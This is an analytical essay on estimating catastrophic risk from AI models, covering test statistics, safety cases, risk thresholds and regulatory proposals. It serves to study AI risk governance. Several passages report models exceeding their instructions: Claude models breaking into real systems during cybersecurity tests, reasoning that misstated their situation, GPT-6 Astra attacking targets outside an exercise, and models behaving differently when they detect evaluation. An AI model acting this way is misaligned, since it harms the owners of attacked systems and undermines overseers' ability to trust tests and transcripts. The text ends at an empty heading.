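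Greater uncertainty can raise a risk even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose a company is 90% confident that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and 10% confident that it is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is about 0.011%. If the incidents shift those confidence levels to 70% and 30%, the overall probability rises to about 0.031%, nearly three times as high. Both numbers are below the directors' limit of 1 in 1,001, so the decision would stay the same even though the rating would change. But the directors cannot tell from the words "low" and "very low" where either rating lies in relation to their limit.

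Their calculation also assigned a value of 0 to holding the model back, which is too simple if the company keeps using the model itself. In its August argument, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from customers' use to be unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use, at least for misalignment that it knew about or that appears only in particular situations. Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its top released models. The risk report still covers that model. By the same reasoning, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protects the public from customers' misuse of it but does not remove the risk from any work it still does inside OpenAI.

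### What clean tests can support

Suppose a model completes n test runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the model's failure rate were higher than 3/n, n test runs would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. The table shows this limit for different numbers of runs, and how many failures a year would occur at that rate if customers used the model a billion times a year.

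| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures permitted in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Two 1993 papers made this point about software that lives depend on. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates such systems need. Aircraft engineers often aim for less than one critical failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a critical failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers could not solve the problem by multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs,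 because nobody could test precisely enough whether the programs failed independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with degrees of belief, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees n clean runs should, on their assumptions, give the next m runs a probability of

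n / (n + m)

of being clean as well. After 3 million clean runs, the probability of a billion uses without a failure is only about 0.3%. For a probability of 95%, the company would need 19 billion clean runs. A person with good reasons to trust the software before testing it would reach that confidence sooner, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

AI companies can run many copies of a model at once, which would be expensive with aircraft. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, or records of a model's work, so a few million test runs may be affordable. It is harder to justify assuming that the runs are independent. If a company tests 3,000 scenarios a thousand times each, it has 3 million runs but only 3,000 scenarios, and if failures depend mostly on the scenario,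 the limit is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a million. Graders must also notice each failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

Even a correct average failure rate gives little information about how the failures will be spread over time. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that causes one copy to fail may cause every copy that encounters it to fail. An average of 1,000 failures a year could mean about three a day, or 10,000 on one afternoon every ten years. Society could absorb three small failures a day much more easily than 10,000 at once.

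### When tests differ from use

The 3/n limit applies to the kind of run that the company tested. Suppose 99% of customers' uses resemble 3,000 clean tests and the other 1% happen in settings that the testers never thought of. The limit for the familiar uses is 0.1%, but the tests put no limit on the others, so the limit for all uses together is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%.

Running 3 million tests of the same kind would lower it only to 1%. The sum has the same form as the one for a flawed safety argument about a collider, and in both, most of the total comes from the untested part.

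Longer tasks cause a similar difficulty. If a model has completed 3,000 one-hour tasks without a failure, its failure rate per hour is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it could still fail on nearly 10% of hundred-hour tasks. This estimate assumes that every hour is equally risky, but a model might start to cut corners only after many hours without success, which one-hour tests would not detect. Anthropic broadened its tests of Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing still had limits.

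A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose the input looks like a test in 90% of 3,000 test runs, and the model always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the input looks like a test in every run, clean runs provide no evidence about ordinary behaviour, however many there are. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation the possibility that this "evaluation awareness" is more common than it believes.

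The breaches of 2026 included an example in reverse. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach real systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found its actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When researchers altered the transcript to make the truth more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. If what a model writes about its situation is a poor guide to what determines its behaviour, testers cannot rely on the transcripts to pick out the 300 runs that the model took to be real and count only those.

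### How a safety case turns evidence into confidence

Tests alone cannot support a very low estimate of risk, so developers also offer safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case about cyberattacks.

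The top claim in the example is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It is supported by the claims that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument because it relies on what the system cannot do. Further claims and evidence support these two claims, down to the "leaves" of the argument, which are statements that people must judge directly.

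Barrett and colleagues took a small part of this argument with seven components, all of which must be true, and asked how confident someone must be in each to have 95% confidence in the whole. They used two methods from an established approach called Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the confidences, which is right if the components are independent:

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 99.3%.

The other adds up the doubts:

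7 × (1 − c) = 0.05, so c ≈ 99.3%.

Adding the doubts never understates the total doubt, even if the components are not independent, and here it gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the confidences because the doubts are so small. With 90% confidence in each component, multiplying gives less than 48% confidence in the whole argument. An argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to reach even 99.3% for a judgement about uncertain future events, and left open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic harms require. They added that an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim might do better.

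Barrett and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim from any probability the claim states. Their example is a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, people can have 95% confidence in this one. But that figure comes from a record of checked forecasts, and developers have no comparable record of safety cases for models as capable as the new one. For the lowest-level claims in a safety case, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a number, see each other's reasons and revise. In their version, AI models take the place of all the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be consistently wrong, and models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

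Their exercise was more useful for finding weak points. A developer who must put a number on each component learns which doubts matter most and can deal with those first. The researchers also recommend that outsiders look for faults in the argument, because developers tend to overlook problems in their own systems.

The example is now out of date. In 2025, one could assume that an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time. OpenAI cannot use one for GPT-6 Astra, because it has concluded that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Its case for release has to rely on safeguards, and therefore on the claim that nobody will get around them.

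### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Anthropic's risk report makes such an argument, stating likelihoods in words. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", based on four observations. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training processes and an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The report also claims that if such misalignment existed, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

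How much the four observations support together depends on whether they are independent. For illustration, let "unlikely" mean 10%, "somewhat unlikely" 30% and "somewhat likely" 60%, and suppose that each figure is what a person who started at even odds would conclude from that observation alone. If the observations are independent, the odds multiply:

(1/9) × (1/9) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 1/441, or about 0.23%.

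With a 40% chance that nothing prevents the catastrophe, the result is about 0.09%, just below the directors' limit of 1 in 1,001. But all four observations may share a weakness, such as that a model with a hidden flaw behaves well whenever people are studying it. If so, the other three might add nothing to the best one, and the result would be 10% × 40%, or 4%, which is 40 times the limit. The directors could therefore justify either decision from the same wording. Anthropic's other claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, could lower both figures.

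Outside reviewers have examined the argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a "relatively lightweight" review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questions the report's methods but affirms that the risk is low.

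METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR received much more private information for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted an important step in the argument for it. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than a second opinion from inside Anthropic, though both rely largely on evidence that Anthropic produced.

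### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers have used safety cases for decades, and Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. That history is one of the main reasons AI researchers adopted the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that what AI researchers call safety cases leave out much of the engineering practice.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until its owners retire it. Engineers identify hazards, decide what level of risk is acceptable and change the design to reduce the danger. Most AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have not found anything too bad. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because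 of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because the test flights didn't crash. They also found that the cyber template Barrett and colleagues used includes evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

They worry that the result could be "paper safety", documents that give formal approval to a decision without making anything safer. Similarly, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

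The comparison with aircraft is fair, but the remedy has a limit. An aircraft engineer can choose a thicker wing spar and calculate the extra load it will bear. AI developers can choose different training data or methods, but they have no equally reliable theory of how each choice changes the chance of a hidden flaw. Records of those choices are still useful evidence, and Anthropic's August argument relies on some of them in its discussion of how the company trained the models. Earlier attention to hazards might also lead a company to avoid a dangerous design that later testing could not fix, such as one that makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. But neither the records nor the earlier attention to hazards would provide the missing 99.3% for each step.

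### Numbers for one route to harm

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, tries to calculate risks from their parts, much as reactor engineers do with fault trees. Murray and colleagues described its method in December 2025, and a companion report applied it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each calculation combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The analysts estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers helped by a model with a given score on published tests of hacking skill.

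The table works through one route, in which criminals extort money from small companies. The figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $173 million | 3.5 times |

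Analysts can take some of the numbers in the first column from crime reports and insurance claims, but those in the second column come mainly from judgement. SaferAI asked human experts in a Delphi study to estimate how a test score would change each quantity, and had AI models play the part of experts and do the same. It then combined their ranges using computer simulation.

Small disagreements multiply along with the estimates. If each of the four increases in the table could be 25% too high or too low, the total could be anything from 1.1 times (almost no change) to 8.4 times. A simulation that treats the four errors as independent will make the extremes look very unlikely, since they occur only when all four errors go the same way. But experts who overestimate what a test score means in practice will probably do so in every row, so their errors would share a cause, as in the pump example.

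For ordinary crime, the estimates can improve. If analysts expect a loss of $173 million and insurers record $60 million, the analysts know they were wrong and can look for the row that caused the error. A company can also use the table to choose safeguards, because halving the chance of success halves the expected loss whatever the other numbers are. There is much less data for estimating the harm from a takeover by a misaligned model. Nobody can count the attempts in a normal year, so even the first column would be guesses.

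### Do the breaches of 2026 form a class?

There are now at least six known cases of harm from models that exceeded their instructions, involving models from two companies. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. It later found a fourth, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The sixth case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

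The six cases could serve as a rough reference class, but like the diesel generators that share one fuel tank, they are too alike to count as independent observations. All six happened in cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards switched off. The four that Anthropic found came from tests by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

Turning the count into a frequency also requires choosing what to divide it by. If each incident counts as one transcript, Anthropic's searches provide several possible denominators.

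| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests in the first search, where internet access seemed possible | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that the wider search flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest frequency is about 2,600 times the lowest. The last frequency is a misleading measure of the models' restraint, because most of the 481 million runs probably gave them no opportunity to break into anything. A better class would contain only runs in which a model had a hacking task, no safeguards and a working connection to real systems. That class is smaller than any in the table, so the frequency in it could be far higher.

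In the wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found all four known incidents again. It found no other case of similar or worse severity, which is somewhat reassuring. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this does not by itself prove that the search is thorough. Anthropic's first search had missed one set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

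The UK AI Security Institute has since measured frequencies in a simulation, where it knows the number of runs. According to The Next Web, it found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so customers would not see these rates. But the results show that this behaviour is common under some conditions and that a newer model can be worse than an older one. That is a reason not to treat a company's earlier models as a safe reference class for its next one.

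People also disagree about what the incidents are examples of. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has pointed to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi, Anthropic later retreated from the letter. In August, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it added that the models' actions were misaligned but that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given.

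Both descriptions could be accurate. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, and the alignment problems explain why they attacked those systems. Knowing this is useful for preventing lesser harms. A company that gives a similar model a hacking task, removes the safeguards and leaves a connection open should expect breaches. It can reduce the danger by securing its tests and training the model to stop at its limits, then check whether breaches become rarer.

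None of the six incidents became a catastrophe. If they were independent and each had the same chance of becoming one, the 95% upper limit on that chance would be 39%. Nuclear regulators can learn more from near-accidents because they have failure rates for the parts that still worked. At Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, the agents were still working on the exercises people had set them. To estimate how close those breaches came to a catastrophe, we would need to know how often a model pursues a larger aim of its own, and none of the six incidents clearly shows a model doing that.

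## Laws and proposals that let a probability decide

Governments that regulate the release of AI models have to decide how much risk is too much, just as the directors do. Four laws and proposals take very different approaches: the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53, a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, and a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Only the last suggests a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

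### What each text requires

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most others alone. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the EU has not published a method for calculating risk. The word "combination" is also unclear. A certainty of one death and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths have the same expected number of deaths, but a regulator who puts severity first would treat the second as worse. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression, which is harder to measure than deaths.

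Companies do much of the assessment themselves. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. A provider can also remove some systems from the high-risk category if it finds that they pose no significant risk.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can check that figure fairly easily, but it is not a probability. The measures for managing the risk must then take its severity and probability into account, but the Act again sets no numerical limit.

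SB 53 specifies the size of the harm more exactly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable a "material" risk must be. While SB 53 was still a bill, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* listed the bill's main duties as publishing safety policies, disclosing risk analyses, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A developer can meet all of these duties and still release a model it considers dangerous.

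Anthropic's draft bill would let a court stop the release of an AI model. The company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the test is a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators who find such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

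In these accounts, the draft sets a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability. "Imminent" describes when something may happen, not how likely it is, so a 1% chance of disaster next week may be imminent while a 90% chance in two years may not be. The test is especially hard to apply to a hidden fault that could appear at any time. The standard of proof also matters. If the judge asked whether a catastrophe was more probable than not, a model with a 10% risk would pass, although that is 100 times the directors' limit. If the judge asked only whether a serious risk existed, someone would still have to decide how large a risk counts as serious.

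Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than a competing U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

### A limit of 1% a month

Of the four texts, only the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would make a probability of catastrophe the legal test. The AI Futures Project wrote it in 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and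 require each company to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month.

| Text | Harm | Probability | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | No number; remaining risk must be "acceptable" | Mostly the provider |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | The same amounts, from three causes | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Evaluators, the Commerce Department and a judge |
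| AI Futures Project | Existential catastrophe | For example, under 1% per company per month | Outside assessors |

The 1% comes from an example in which developing AI at full speed, from systems that automate all coding to systems that outperform top experts at nearly everything, would take 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

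The calculation is right for 18 months. If the three companies' risks are independent and each is exactly at the limit, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. But regulation is supposed to slow development, and if the same progress took 30 months, the limit would permit a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or 60%. A government that wanted to keep the total at 40% would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer.

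The AI Futures Project calls its 1% figure "enormously high". Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit of one in a billion, and the outcome would be much worse. The project defends the figure as the best the United States might achieve without an agreement with China. This reasoning supports 1% as the least bad figure available, but it doesn't show that people would accept that risk if they had a safer choice.

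### The case for risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the probability above which the risk of a given harm is considered too high. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of British nuclear safety, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which require extra protection once a model can do something dangerous, and compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training.

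Their best argument is that a risk threshold forces people to decide how much risk is acceptable before they see the estimate for a particular model. A company that waits until its model is finished may decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A threshold can also help a government or company focus its safety work where it reduces risk most. And it leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a law that listed today's safeguards might soon be out of date.

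They also admit that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend basing decisions mostly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds mainly to help set them. They say risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

Suppose a government will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Analysts estimate that a model with certain skills would create a 0.5% chance without safeguards, and that a set of safeguards would stop nine attempts in ten. This would reduce the estimated risk to 0.05%, so the government requires those safeguards for any model that passes a test of the skills. Officials then only have to check test scores and safeguards.

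This rule is easier to enforce, but it still depends on the original guess. If the true chance without safeguards is 5%, the rule permits a risk of 0.5%, five times the government's limit, even if every company passes its inspections. However, experts can examine the estimate once, in public, instead of arguing about it before every release.

### One rule for many releases

A government that may judge hundreds of models is closer to Peirce's unlimited community than directors deciding about one, because it can adopt a rule that works well for releases as a whole even if nobody can say much about any one of them.

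This argument works for disasters that society survives. Suppose a regulator approves 300 independent releases and estimates that each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster of the size in SB 53. It should expect three disasters. If there are 12, the estimates were probably too low, because 12 or more would occur less than one time in 10,000 if they were right. The regulator can then raise its estimates and tighten the rule.

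The argument fails when a single catastrophe could end the series, because the regulator may not survive long enough for the results to average out. If each release independently carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the probability of no catastrophe after n releases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about one half after 69 releases.

A clean record would again be weak evidence. It would take about 295 clean releases to favour a risk of 1% over a risk of 2% by 20 to 1. Even if the risk is 1%, the chance of that many clean releases in a row is only about 5%, so a regulator who needs this evidence would probably cause the catastrophe while collecting it.

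The regulator has another reason to use numbers, because it judges many releases and can limit their total risk. To keep the risk from 1,000 releases below 1%, it must hold each one to about 1 in 100,000. The directors would accept 1 in 1,001, which is about 100 times as high. Each company could stay within its own limit and still contribute to a total risk that nobody chose.

### Decisions without a stated number

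Supporters of risk thresholds can also argue that officials who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Let B be the benefit of a successful release, L the loss from a catastrophe and 0 the value of holding the model back. The release has a positive expected value when the probability of catastrophe is below

p* = B / (B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 1,000, p* is 1 in 1,001, the directors' figure. An official who weighs expected values and allows the release must think the risk is below this figure.

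The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Suppose a catastrophe from either of two models would cost 1,000, and an official blocks the one with a benefit of 50 but allows the one with a benefit of 1. The formula implies that the official is treating the first model's risk as above 4.8% and the second's as below 0.1%. People can reasonably ask for evidence that the first model is nearly 50 times as dangerous.

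This is a useful test of consistency, but it can't show that either figure is right. It also gives only a limit, and only if the official bases the decision on expected value. An official may allow a release because the law gives no power to stop it, or block one because the official believes nobody should impose such a risk on others without their consent. In those cases, the implied number would not reflect the reason for the decision.

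### Who must justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They object most strongly to using these estimates to justify coercion, because a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing models that anyone can download and change. The ban would burden the people and companies that use such models, and the government would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justifies it.

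They do not object to private decision-makers using the same forecasts. In their view, the directors may hold their model back because one adviser has a bad feeling about it, but the state may not force them to hold it back for that reason. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

One reply is that allowing a release also imposes a risk without consent. If a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, people who never use it bear that risk and cannot opt out. Believing that the risk is negligible is as controversial as believing that it is large, so if the state must justify a ban to the company, the company should also have to justify the release to everyone else.

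Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state which coerces people needs a better justification than one which merely fails to protect them. States do restrict dangerous activities before anyone is hurt, but when they ban drunk driving they can cite crash statistics that a sceptical driver can check. On extinction from AI, neither side can offer evidence its opponents could check in the same way. The dispute is then about what to do when nobody can meet the standard of proof. Freedom is a sensible default when people can see the harm and change the rule afterwards, but it is much harder to defend when the first serious mistake may cause extinction. That possibility is a reason for caution only if the danger is credible.

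A reader of their essay pointed out that policy-makers need to know how much a law would change the risk, not just how large the risk is. For climate change, researchers can estimate what would happen without efforts to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a good product, so it is unclear what "no effort" would mean for AI. A legislator who accepts an estimate of a 10% risk of extinction still doesn't know whether a licensing law would change it to 9% or 11%.

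### Who supplies the number

A legal limit gives companies a strong reason to influence the estimate. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" under the EU AI Act, in which a company chooses a calculation method that puts its system in a less regulated category. Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, and that some of their staff may own shares in the AI companies where they used to work.

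The AI Futures Project lists similar weaknesses in its own proposal. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Because the estimate is a judgement, nobody could prove that an assessor was biased.

The weights in the average could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.2% and the company is over the limit. If the government gives the assessor with the highest estimate a weight of 20% and the other two 40% each, the average is 0.84% and the company may continue. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which prevents some favouritism, but someone still has to choose the weights without a record of correct forecasts to base them on.

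*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models run by a government or outside agency read each company's code and research notes, then forecast the probability of specific disasters over periods from one month to a year. These forecasters would have no fees to lose, and people could compare their forecasts of smaller events with what happened. But they might make the same errors as the models they were judging, and forecasters that predict small events well might not predict catastrophes well.

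The AI Futures Project also suggests rules that don't require estimating the probability of catastrophe. One would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they must publish. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to help develop new ones. Auditors could check compliance with either rule more easily than they could check an estimate of a 1% risk. But these rules would slow both safe and dangerous projects, and a company would gain nothing under them by choosing a safer design.

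### A risk between 0.01% and 10%

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow one release, using the directors' values of 1 for success, −1,000 for a catastrophe and 0 for holding the model back. The evidence shows only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 10%, a narrower range than in some forecasts of extinction from AI.

The release has an expected value of about 0.90 at the lower end of the range and −99.1 at the upper end, and the range alone doesn't determine which end to use.

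The worst-case rule, which Höltgen suggested for cautious people with imprecise probabilities, compares the lowest expected value of each option. Here those values are −99.1 and 0, so the regulator holds the model back.

A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. The EU has long used a precautionary principle to justify protective measures when the science is uncertain. One strict version would forbid the release unless the developer shows that the risk is below a fixed limit, such as 0.1%. The developer cannot show this, so the regulator again holds the model back.

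These two rules give the same result here, but they would differ if a successful release were worth 200. The expected value at a 10% risk would be 180 − 100, or 80, so the worst-case rule would allow the release despite a one in ten chance of catastrophe, while the precautionary rule would still forbid it. The worst-case rule is therefore less cautious than its name suggests when the benefit is large. The precautionary rule is too cautious, since it would forbid the release however large the benefit.

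A regulator who is willing to weigh the two ends of the range can go further. On these figures, releasing the model has a positive expected value only if the regulator is more than about 99.1% sure that the risk is 0.01% rather than 10%. The regulator can therefore decide without an exact probability, given a reason to take 10% seriously. But this depends on the loss of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, because a large enough loss can let even a tiny, unfounded probability determine the decision.

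The remaining option is to delay and learn more. Suppose a further test would reveal which estimate is right, and the regulator considers both equally likely. There is then a one-half chance that the result would permit a release worth 0.90, so the test is worth up to 0.45.

However, the test must be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it always clears a model whose risk is 0.01% but also clears one in 100 models whose risk is 10%. After a clear result, there is a 1% chance that the risk is 10%, which is slightly too high to allow the release. The regulator would therefore hold the model back whatever the result, and the test is worthless. If the test wrongly clears only one dangerous model in 1,000, it is worth about 0.40.

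| Rule | Comparison with holding back, worth 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.01% | Release is worth 0.90 | Release |
| Expected value at 10% | Release is worth −99.1 | Hold back |
| Worst-case rule | Lowest value of release is −99.1 | Hold back |
| Precautionary rule | Developer cannot show a risk below 0.1% | Hold back |
| Delay for a perfect test | Test is worth up to 0.45 at even odds | Delay if the test costs less |

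Strangely, a regulator following a strict worst-case rule would skip the test, however informative it was. If testing adds a loss of 0.2 and the model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator takes that loss and still has to hold the model back, which is worse than holding it back at once.

Delay is the most attractive choice when there is a test worth waiting for. The regulator learns little from waiting alone, since a model kept in storage for a year produces no evidence about what would have happened if the company had released it.

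### When caution adds risk

All these comparisons assume that holding the model back is worth 0, but holding it back may also carry a risk. Suppose a competitor would otherwise release a less careful model with a 0.2% chance of the same catastrophe, and this company's release would prevent that. Holding back is then worth −2, and releasing is better at any risk below about 0.3%, three times the earlier limit. Every company can convince itself that this is true of its competitors, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the release would replace the other model.

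In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines the problem for a whole industry, using the AI Futures Project's guesses as inputs. In his model, part of the danger comes from building stronger AI and part from running the AI that already exists. Slower development leaves more time for safety research but also more months in which existing systems could cause a catastrophe. Whether a delay reduces the total danger depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured.

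He therefore asks what results a government can guarantee at every level of research productivity it cannot rule out. In his scenario, the government can keep the monthly risk below a limit and delay development by no more than a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as his main estimate. One policy that works at 69% starts by putting all computing power into safety research. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If the research is only half as productive as the main estimate, his simulated risk limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points.

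Competition between countries can have a similar effect. In another scenario, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a monthly risk limit in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own AI but raises the risk for the world. The limit slows the leader most at the end, when a rival country can catch up while AI is most dangerous. These results come from invented scenarios and are not forecasts, but they show that a regulator cannot assume that the strictest limit is the safest.

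### Pricing AI disasters like terrorism

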